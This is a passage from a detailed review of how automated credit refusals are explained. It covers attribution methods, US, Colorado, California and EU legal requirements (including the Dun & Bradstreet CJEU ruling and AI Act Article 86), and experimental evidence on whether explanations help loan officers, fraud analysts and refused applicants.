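Attribution can even draw attention away from a mistake. Suppose the lender also approves anyone with a guarantor, and the file wrongly records that the applicant has none. If the reference applicant has no guarantor either, that feature's Shapley value is 0, because both applicants have the same value for it. A list of the highest-scoring features would leave out the error, even though correcting it would reverse the decision.

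A ranking might still save time when a file contains hundreds of entries, so attribution can be useful for this purpose without being necessary. It would be most helpful to people whose lender neither discloses its rule nor lets them test how different inputs would change the decision.

### Facts the model ignored

A decision can also be wrong because whoever made it never considered an important fact. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. For example, a student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The refused applicant might show eight years of rent paid on time, which neither of the lender's two rules covers.

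They support this with a theorem that perfect predictions from more evidence lead, on average, to no more normatively incorrect decisions than perfect predictions from less. This is true for a threshold of 50%, but it can fail at other thresholds if all errors count equally. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment and every applicant appears to have a 92% chance. The lender approves everyone, and 8% of its decisions are wrong. If new evidence shows that half the applicants have a 96% chance and the other half 88%, the lender refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and 46% of its decisions are wrong. The argument holds if a default counts nine times as much as a missed good loan, which is the weighting a 90% threshold implies.

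In practice, the lender usually has no model of how rent payments affect repayment, so the applicant has to argue the point and the two sides end up negotiating. A justification can show the applicant what to argue, which an attribution score of 0.5 for credit history would not. If the lender explains that it requires 24 months of history because a shorter record is too little evidence of whether someone pays reliably, the applicant knows that a long record of paying rent is a relevant answer.

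Providing this evidence costs lenders money and may reveal something about their models. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without it, people cannot effectively use a right to contest decisions.

### What people say they need

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. They showed each person a fictional letter from their city that accused them of illegal holiday letting, warned of a fine of up to €21,750 and mentioned that an AI system had helped to detect the case. The scenario was based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed.

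The participants then received an information sheet with SHAP-style scores, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous. All of them mainly wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the scores did not satisfy them. "Don't give me these numbers," one said. They wanted a concrete reason and a clear way to put the matter right. Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision, to check whether they had broken it.

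The other information they wanted depended on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew little were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they didn't know how they would use the information. People with moderate knowledge asked about the data, including possible bias and breaches of privacy. Those interested in the weights and in how developers had built the model were mainly people with experience of AI fairness.

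Participants also wanted help with the process. They generally preferred a human reviewer, and many asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. Some thought people could realistically challenge the system itself only as a group, since those with the same experience could compare cases and find patterns in its errors.

The study was small and hypothetical, and it did not compare the scores with a counterfactual or a quoted rule. An accusation of illegal letting also differs from a loan refusal because it concerns something that either happened or didn't. A loan applicant can ask for proof of the figures on file, but nobody can prove that the applicant would have defaulted.

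Participants agreed that correcting the system's mistakes should not be their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One wanted city employees to challenge the system's output before sending any letter. A lender could do much of this checking too, by asking applicants to confirm their figures and comparing several models before refusing anyone.

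## What the law requires an explanation to contain

US credit law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, while EU data protection law requires an account of how the system used the person's data. Both require the explanation to be accurate. None of the laws discussed here clearly requires a lender to give attribution scores or advice on how to succeed next time.

### The principal reasons for refusing credit

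The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is a US federal law against discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or that their score was too low.

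The official interpretation of these rules, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, covers how many reasons a lender must give and in how much detail:

- There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
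- If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

The CFPB's suggested methods for picking these reasons involve a calculation much like attribution, but the applicant receives only the names of the factors.

For the refused applicant, the shortest statement of reasons might be:

> We have refused your loan application. The principal reasons are your debt-to-income ratio and the length of your credit history.

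The lender would add its name and address, a standard paragraph about discrimination, and the name of the federal agency that oversees it. The lender would not have to mention either limit, the applicant's own figures, or the need to fix both problems. It could even replace the second sentence of its first letter with a notice that the applicant has 60 days to ask for the reasons.

The lender's duty to name both problems may depend on whether its system checks both limits. If it does, each problem is an automatic ground for refusal, and leaving one out would appear to break the rules. But if the system checks debts first and stops as soon as an applicant fails, it never checks this applicant's credit history, so a letter that named only the debt ratio would arguably be accurate. The CFPB's interpretation does not address this case.

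Two proposals discussed earlier may also conflict with the accuracy requirement. A US lender that added an irrelevant condition such as "age under 30" to protect its model, as Zhong and colleagues propose, would probably break the rule that reasons must describe the factors actually considered. Buijsman would let a black box approve some applicants and have staff explain any refusals. But the CFPB says that if a scoring system neither approves nor refuses an application, and staff then refuse it, the reasons must come from both stages, so the lender might still have to explain why the black box did not approve the applicant.

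A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender relies on a report from a credit bureau, as this lender probably did for the credit history. The lender must tell the applicant that it used the report and that they have the right to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) explained that a lender that also used a credit score must give the score, the range of possible scores, and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or up to five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit.

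The credit score is a single number for the applicant as a whole, and the key factors behind it are listed without numbers. The CFPB says that listing these factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons under ECOA. The factors explain the credit score, which may not be why the lender refused the loan.

### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

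The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, which has no exception for complex models. A lender that cannot tell why its model rejected an applicant therefore seems to have the same duty as before, although the regulator no longer says this explicitly. On this reading, a lender may use SHAP or LIME to choose its reasons but remains responsible for their accuracy.

### Colorado and California

Two sets of state rules on automated decisions are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. One is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. It replaced a broader AI law that the state passed in 2024 but that never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law.

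The new law covers technology that uses personal data to produce a score, recommendation or other output that materially influences an important decision, such as whether to grant a loan. Software that applies the lender's two limits would probably count. After an unfavourable decision, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to:

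- find out which system it used, who developed it, and what types and sources of data went into it
- obtain their data and correct factual mistakes
- have a human reconsider the decision, where this is commercially reasonable

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties.

The law does not explicitly require reasons, but the attorney general has proposed rules that would. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require organisations to state the principal reasons "with specificity". The draft accepts "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough, so the requirement is less demanding than it sounds. However, an organisation that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be in breach.

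The draft would require organisations, as federal law does, to disclose any fact that led to automatic refusal. In one sample notice, a home buyer learns that their income is above a grant programme's $75,000 limit, which means automatic denial. The notice gives a sufficient reason and the rule behind it, but no attribution score or advice. The draft comes closest to requiring advice when a refusal results from incomplete information, because the organisation must then say what else it would need to make a decision.

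These details could still change. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, and the attorney general has until 1 January to adopt final rules. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several provisions of the revised draft go beyond the law. The Chamber also wants businesses to have at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published.

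For loan refusals, the August draft mostly relies on the federal notice. The lender would send that notice within 30 days and add information about the system and the applicant's rights, for example:

> We used an automated system to make this decision. The link below shows the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. You can also use the link to get a copy of your data, correct mistakes, or ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

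California's regulations are narrower but give people more information. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data use, and only to systems that make significant decisions without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). People can ask what the system is for, how it processed their data, what output it produced and how the business used that output. With some exceptions, the business must also offer an alternative to the automated process or an appeal to a human.

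Zweifel-Keegan's summary of the right to information includes the system's "parameters". A business might meet that requirement with attribution scores, but this lender could simply state its two limits:

> Our system checks whether applicants meet our lending limits. Your debt payments are 45% of your income, and our limit is 40%. Your credit history is 12 months long, and our minimum is 24. The system therefore refused your application automatically. We will not use this result in future decisions.

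However, California's privacy law exempts data covered by a federal law on financial privacy, so many loan applications may fall outside these regulations.

### The refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to access the data organisations hold about them. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. The leading case on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025.

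A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court had ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment. The company replied that it had already told CK enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. The score suggested very good credit, although the operator had refused CK the contract because of poor credit.

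An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but the Vienna city council, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court. That court appointed an expert, who recommended that the company disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK had received for each factor
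- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores from the six months before and after the assessment, to check that the company had applied the same calculation.

Values for each factor would be close to a feature attribution, especially if the score was a simple sum. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether CK was entitled to this kind of detail, including the influence of each input on the rating. It also asked whether the information must be enough to challenge the decision and check its accuracy, and what should happen if the company claims the information is a trade secret.

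### What counts as meaningful information

The Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of their data the system used. The complexity of a system does not exempt an organisation from this duty.

The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It also cited official guidelines under which an organisation need not disclose its full algorithm. The Court did not adopt the expert's list or rule that CK must learn how much each input counted. An organisation could still use attribution as part of its explanation, but the judgment does not require it.

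The Court was also cautious about counterfactuals, saying that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly says that this "could in particular be appropriate". Some commentators have nevertheless presented it as a requirement. Heise online's news report *ECJ* follows the judgment more closely, calling such information "potentially sufficient". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) wrote that organisations must provide detailed information on "the data and formulas", which is hard to reconcile with the Court's view that they need not disclose the full algorithm.

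Even if a national court required this information, it would be a counterfactual explanation and not recourse, because the Court did not limit it to data the person can change.

The GDPR lets people contest fully automated decisions and ask for human intervention, and the Court reasoned that they cannot use these rights effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. A different part of Article 15 gives people the right to check whether their data are correct, so the refused applicant could ask for the figures on file as well as the explanation.

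If the applicant asked for an explanation under the GDPR, the lender might reply:

> We compared two facts about you with fixed limits. Your debt payments are 45% of your income, and we accept up to 40%. Your credit history is 12 months, and we require at least 24. We refuse anyone who fails either test.

If a national court took up the Court's suggestion, a shorter reply might be enough: "We would have approved your application if your debt payments had been at most 40% of your income and your credit history at least 24 months." Either reply would be more useful to the applicant than the US notice, because it gives both limits and shows that both problems have to be fixed.

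The lender might object that its limits are trade secrets. It would then have to give them to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the lender's interests against the applicant's and decide how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. These systems are listed in Annex III and include ones that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

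Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. If a loan officer had refused the applicant after considering an AI system's risk score, the applicant could still ask for an explanation. But the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it would add little if the GDPR covered the decision.

The refused applicant might have no right under Article 86 at all. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would not apply if the lender's staff had chosen the two limits themselves. If a machine learning system had derived the limits from past loans and a loan officer had made the final decision, the explanation might be:

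> An AI system recommended that we refuse your application, and a loan officer agreed. The main elements of the decision were that your debt payments are high compared with your income and that your credit history is short.

Article 86 does not mention attribution scores or advice on how to change the outcome. A lender could describe the "main elements" of a decision by quoting the rule that decided the case. A lawyer could also infer from the phrase that the factors must be ranked, and argue that a lender with a complex model would need attribution to rank them.

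The date from which people can use this right is uncertain. The original date was 2 August 2026. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted amendments to the Act. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises them for doing little more than buying time. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main deadline for Annex III systems is now 2 December 2027.

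Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, not in the chapter that sets the requirements for high-risk systems. One could therefore argue that the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. A lender could reply that the right depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and that nobody can rely on it until those rules apply. It is safer for an applicant to assume that the right will be available from 2 December 2027.

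## Evidence on people who decide with AI advice

Some lenders leave the final decision to a loan officer who sees an AI system's recommendation. An explanation is supposed to help the officer judge when to follow or overrule the recommendation. Researchers have tested this idea with fraud analysts, doctors and many online volunteers, often using feature attributions. On average, people who see an explanation decide only slightly better than people who get AI advice without one.

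### What to measure

An experiment has to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) criticises a well-known 2018 study for not doing this. In that study, five anaesthetists tried to detect the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery, with and without a system that showed predictions and SHAP explanations. They did better with the system, but the study never tested the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone may account for all of the improvement.

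Accuracy should also be broken down by whether the advice was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when a person first decides alone and then sees advice that disagrees:

| | Person keeps own decision | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Advice is right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

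If the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice.

A persuasive explanation can raise accuracy without helping people tell good advice from bad. Suppose a loan officer and an AI disagree about 100 applicants, and the AI is right about 70 of them. If an explanation makes the officer switch to the AI's answer 10 percentage points more often, whether or not the AI is right, the officer corrects seven wrong decisions and reverses three right ones. If the AI were right about only 40 applicants, the officer would correct four wrong decisions and reverse six right ones.

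*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed experiments on getting people to follow good advice and reject bad advice. It classed the interventions' effects as positive in seven cases, negative in five, and absent or not explicit in six. These figures cover all kinds of interventions, not just explanations.

### When an explanation could help

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to estimate how much an explanation could improve a decision before anyone tests it on people. They describe a task by the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a score u(a, s) for taking action a in state s. The best possible average score for someone who sees information V is:

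R(V) = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

This is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how the information relates to the outcomes and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Without information about individual cases, this decision-maker would take the same action every time, which gives the baseline R(∅).

Suppose 80% of a lender's applicants would repay, and a decision scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Approving everyone then scores 0.80. If perfect use of the applicants' files would score 0.90, Guo and colleagues' three measures work as follows:

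- The theoretic value is R(X) − R(∅), where X is everything in the file. Here it is 0.10, the most that anyone could gain from looking at individual cases.
- The human-complementary value is R(X) − R(H), where H is the decisions that officers make without the explanation. If those decisions contain enough information to score 0.87, only 0.03 is left to gain.
- The behavioural value is the actual difference in people's average score with and without the explanation, which researchers can only find by experiment.

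Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the file and the prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who already has both. SHAP scores, LIME scores and counterfactuals can therefore improve decisions only for people who don't make full use of the file. For example, an attribution might draw an officer's attention to a missed payment they had overlooked. If officers also know things not in the file, perhaps from meeting the applicant, the upper limit has to account for that knowledge.

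The framework also depends on choosing the right score. An attribution might show an officer that accurate advice relies on a feature the bank considers unfair, leading the officer to reject it. A score that measured only repayment would count that rejection as a mistake. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem has been specified wrongly.

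Guo and colleagues used their measures to reanalyse two older experiments. In the first, from 2019, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting words according to their LIME scores raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing two similar reviews raised it by 8. In the second, from 2021, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than 2 points.

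The difference makes sense given what people could do without help. Their own judgements of the hotel reviews contained little information, so they had a lot to gain. For the product reviews, the explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgements lacked. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the second result before the experiment.

But highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points, and the margins of error for the three methods overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words LIME picked. Any highlighting may make people more willing to follow the AI. That would have helped here, because people judging the reviews alone were right only 51.1% of the time, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026).

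Guo and colleagues also used real chest X-rays and radiology reports to simulate decisions about whether to order a biopsy. Explanations that showed similar cases contained more information about the patient's condition than SHAP or LIME scores did. But none of these explanations added much to the decisions the researchers derived from the reports. No doctors took part, so the simulation does not show which kind of explanation doctors would use best.

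### Fraud review under realistic conditions

Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with a large online retailer whose model gives each transaction a fraud risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves most transactions with low scores and declines those with high ones. Analysts review transactions with scores between 500 and 617.

An experiment with the same retailer in 2021 had credited explanations with a rise in accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated it with the same three professional analysts but made it more like their real work:

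- Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, its actual rate, instead of 50%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague instead of having to approve or decline it.
- The main measure was lost revenue. Approving a fraud counted as a loss of three times the transaction's value, and blocking a legitimate purchase as a loss of 0.8 times its value.
- Two further conditions used fake explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

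The analysts reviewed 500 transactions under each of seven conditions. The real explanations showed the six features with the largest attribution scores, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. TreeSHAP is a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, and TreeInterpreter is another attribution method for these models.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
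|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

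The risk score alone made the analysts much faster and more accurate. They blocked fewer legitimate purchases but missed about as many frauds. Because a missed fraud costs more than a blocked purchase, lost revenue did not clearly fall.

Adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correctness. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per transaction and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Analysts caught a smaller share of frauds with each type of explanation than with the score alone. This difference was not statistically significant, but 500 transactions contain only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline.

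The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. The share of decisions they were sure about was more than 10 percentage points higher with real explanations than with the score alone. A bank that asked its staff whether they liked the explanations could therefore conclude that the explanations worked.

Three people are too few to represent fraud analysts. All three also saw the TreeSHAP explanations first and the fake ones last, so practice may explain why random features slowed them less than TreeSHAP did. The study still gives good reason to doubt the more favourable 2021 result, which came from the same three people under less realistic conditions.

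### Whether people read the explanations

An explanation can't help someone who barely looks at it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict which university students would drop out. Each participant judged 15 students, first alone and then after seeing a suggestion from an AI that was correct for 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw how much each feature had counted, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. The analysis covers 283 people.

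In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. Participants also spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases. But their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the advice, and quick decisions were at least as accurate as slow ones, so they weren't simply careless. They seem to have read selectively, spending about half as long on advice that agreed with their first choice, as the advice in the hidden test always did.

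When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. The format of the explanation mattered, even though the bar chart and the text gave the same kind of information. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with the chart and 6.5 times as high with the text, though both estimates are very uncertain.

The texts were especially persuasive for people with no AI experience. They switched in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and 73.3% of cases where it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. People with AI experience who saw the texts switched in 51.1% of cases where the AI was right and 36.9% where it was wrong. They avoided more errors but also rejected more good advice.

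Spillner and colleagues had planned to study something else and analysed these patterns after seeing the data, so new experiments need to confirm them. Professionals who are accountable for their decisions might also read explanations more carefully than the participants did. But if a bank's staff behave similarly, they will give least attention to an explanation when they and the AI make the same mistake.

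Asking people to decide before they see the advice may reduce overreliance on it. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which methods of this kind reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked them less. In Spillner and colleagues' own data, people who took longer to make their first choice were less likely to change it. Deciding first could therefore also make people more likely to reject good advice.

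### The pooled effect of explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study measured how often people chose correctly between two options, and compared separate groups of participants. The comparison between AI advice with and without explanations covers about 7,700 people.

The results use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

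| Explanations compared with AI advice alone | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
| All explanations, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 means about one more correct decision in every 100. AI advice and explanations together had an effect of 0.52 compared with no help, so most of the benefit comes from the advice.

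Only attributions have a clearly positive result, but the differences between the types were not significant, so the table doesn't show that attributions work better than examples or counterfactuals. Even the small overall benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, using signs such as unclear assignment to groups or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk and a non-significant 0.05 in those at low risk.

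An older and broader meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), used a stricter baseline. It compared people working with AI to whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64), but worse than the better of people or AI alone (−0.23). The shortfall was about the same with explanations (−0.25) as without them (−0.21).

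The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. AI systems have improved a lot since these experiments, so people may now be the weaker partner in more tasks.

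These averages suggest that people don't need attributions to benefit from AI advice, but they don't rule out larger effects in particular settings. Haag found considerable variation between studies, and some papers report gains, including *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024).

### What sets the favourable results apart

The best-supported difference is whether people find out if their decisions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed Vaccaro and colleagues' data and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (effect size −0.31). With both explanations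 and feedback, they tended to do better (0.30), although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

A plausible reason is that people need feedback to learn which explanations accompany good advice. However, none of the experiments randomly assigned who got feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. The favourable estimate is also based on only 24 results.

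If the finding holds, it is discouraging for lending, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a refused applicant would have. Berger and colleagues expect delayed or noisy feedback to be much less useful. Fraud analysts get better feedback. Those in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study said the lack of it was an important difference from their normal work, so explanations might help them more in their real jobs than they did in the experiment.

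Haag argues that an explanation works best when its form suits the decision. In one study of medical images, explanations of why the AI gave its answer took less effort to use and led to better decisions than explanations of how the model worked or what would change its answer. In an investment task, "why" explanations changed how people weighed the information and sometimes made their decisions worse. Haag's account fits the mixed results, but it was devised after they were known, and a bank can't yet use it to choose an explanation.

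A third possibility is that explanations help when they make advice easier to check. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) describes earlier research in which explanations made people accept correct and incorrect recommendations alike. It also cites a cost-benefit study in which explanations reduced overreliance in some situations. Feature attributions rarely make advice easy to check, whereas a loan officer can compare a quoted rule with the applicant's figures in seconds.

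People can also do more with information about features than accept or reject the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of each patient and gave it feedback about particular features. The AI then used the feedback to revise its assessment. Together, they were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, but it shows a use for feature-level information that most studies don't test.

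### Alternatives to explaining the advice

*Beyond AI advice* examined ten datasets, four of which included conditions with explanations. In the dataset with expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve on AI advice alone. A method that combined independent human and AI judgements raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. This method was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 conditions with explanations. It did worse in some conditions of the hotel review task, where people on their own were barely better than chance.

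Another option is to tell people how likely the advice is to be right. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count this as part of explainable AI, since it gives people direct information about what they need to know. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested the idea on 110 people in five groups. In four groups, the AI was right 66% of the time, but the groups differed in how well the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People's accuracy after seeing the advice ranged from 67% to 78% across these groups and was higher when the AI's confidence was more informative. In the fifth group, the AI was right only 55% of the time, yet people also reached 78%.

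The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 21 to 23 people. But the differences are large compared with the pooled effect of explanations, and they suggest that a loan officer may gain more from a well-founded warning that the AI is unsure than from a list of the features it used.

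## Evidence on people who receive the decision

Unlike a loan officer, who decides whether to follow an AI's advice, a refused applicant has to deal with a decision someone else has made. Researchers measure whether people in the applicant's position like an explanation, understand the system better because of it, or get a better result when they try again. An explanation may provide some of these benefits without the others.

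The evidence comes from seven studies, none of which followed real applicants after a real refusal. Most participants were recruited online and imagined a refusal, advised fictional students or guessed a system's decisions. The studies therefore cannot show whether a letter with attribution scores or recourse advice makes a refused borrower more likely to get a loan later. Tests on people are also rare in this field. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, of which only 21% included any test with users.

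### Planning a second application

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of recourse advice with reason codes. Participants acted as career counsellors for students rejected for an internship. Each student's CV showed zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a simple model used a weighted sum of the stars to decide who got the internship. Participants read feedback from the hiring manager and then chose up to four courses for the student, each of which added one star to a skill.

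The feedback in the first experiment was either a counterfactual, which showed the star ratings of one CV that the employer would have accepted, or reason codes, which listed the three most important skills in order.

Most courses were available in only some of the three semesters, and neither the model nor the explanations included this timetable. Participants learned that the students were struggling to pay their rent, so a good plan had to succeed quickly. Participants earned a bonus of 5 cents for a successful plan that took two semesters, 1 cent for one that took three, and nothing for one that failed.

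In half of the tasks, the student could finish the courses implied by the counterfactual in two semesters. In the other half, those courses took three semesters, but one other combination would have worked in two. The second half tests Barocas and colleagues' worry that advice can be unsuitable because the decision maker knows so little about the person's life.

Upadhyay and colleagues ran two more experiments, replacing the counterfactual with attribution scores in the second and with two counterfactuals in the third. They analysed data from 100 people in each of the first two experiments and 102 in the third. The table shows the share of plans that succeeded and the average number of semesters that successful plans took.

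| Experiment | Explanation | Successful plans | Semesters when the timetable suited the advice | Semesters when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Attribution scores | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

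Upadhyay and colleagues expected the counterfactual to produce more successful plans than reason codes, but the difference in the first experiment was not significant. This is surprising because anyone who copied the counterfactual exactly was certain to succeed.

When the timetable did not suit the advice, the counterfactual led participants to make much slower plans. Their successful plans averaged 2.90 semesters, which means that about nine in ten took three semesters. Participants with reason codes found the faster combination about half the time. Most people who saw a counterfactual followed it closely. Many of those with reason codes noticed that the most important skill was available too late, and chose more courses in the second most important one.

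They could do this because one skill could make up for another. The model gave the skills weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so two courses in each of the top two skills added 2.6 to a student's score, while three courses in the top skill added 2.4. Participants did not see the weights, but they could guess a substitute from the ranking.

The lender that refused the applicant allows no such substitution, so a ranked list might lead the applicant to work only on the first item and fail again. The reason codes in the experiment were also unusually good advice, because the student could improve every skill on the list, and improving any of them always raised the score. In Cheon and colleagues' tests of lending models, by contrast, many lists contained no feature that could lead to approval on its own.

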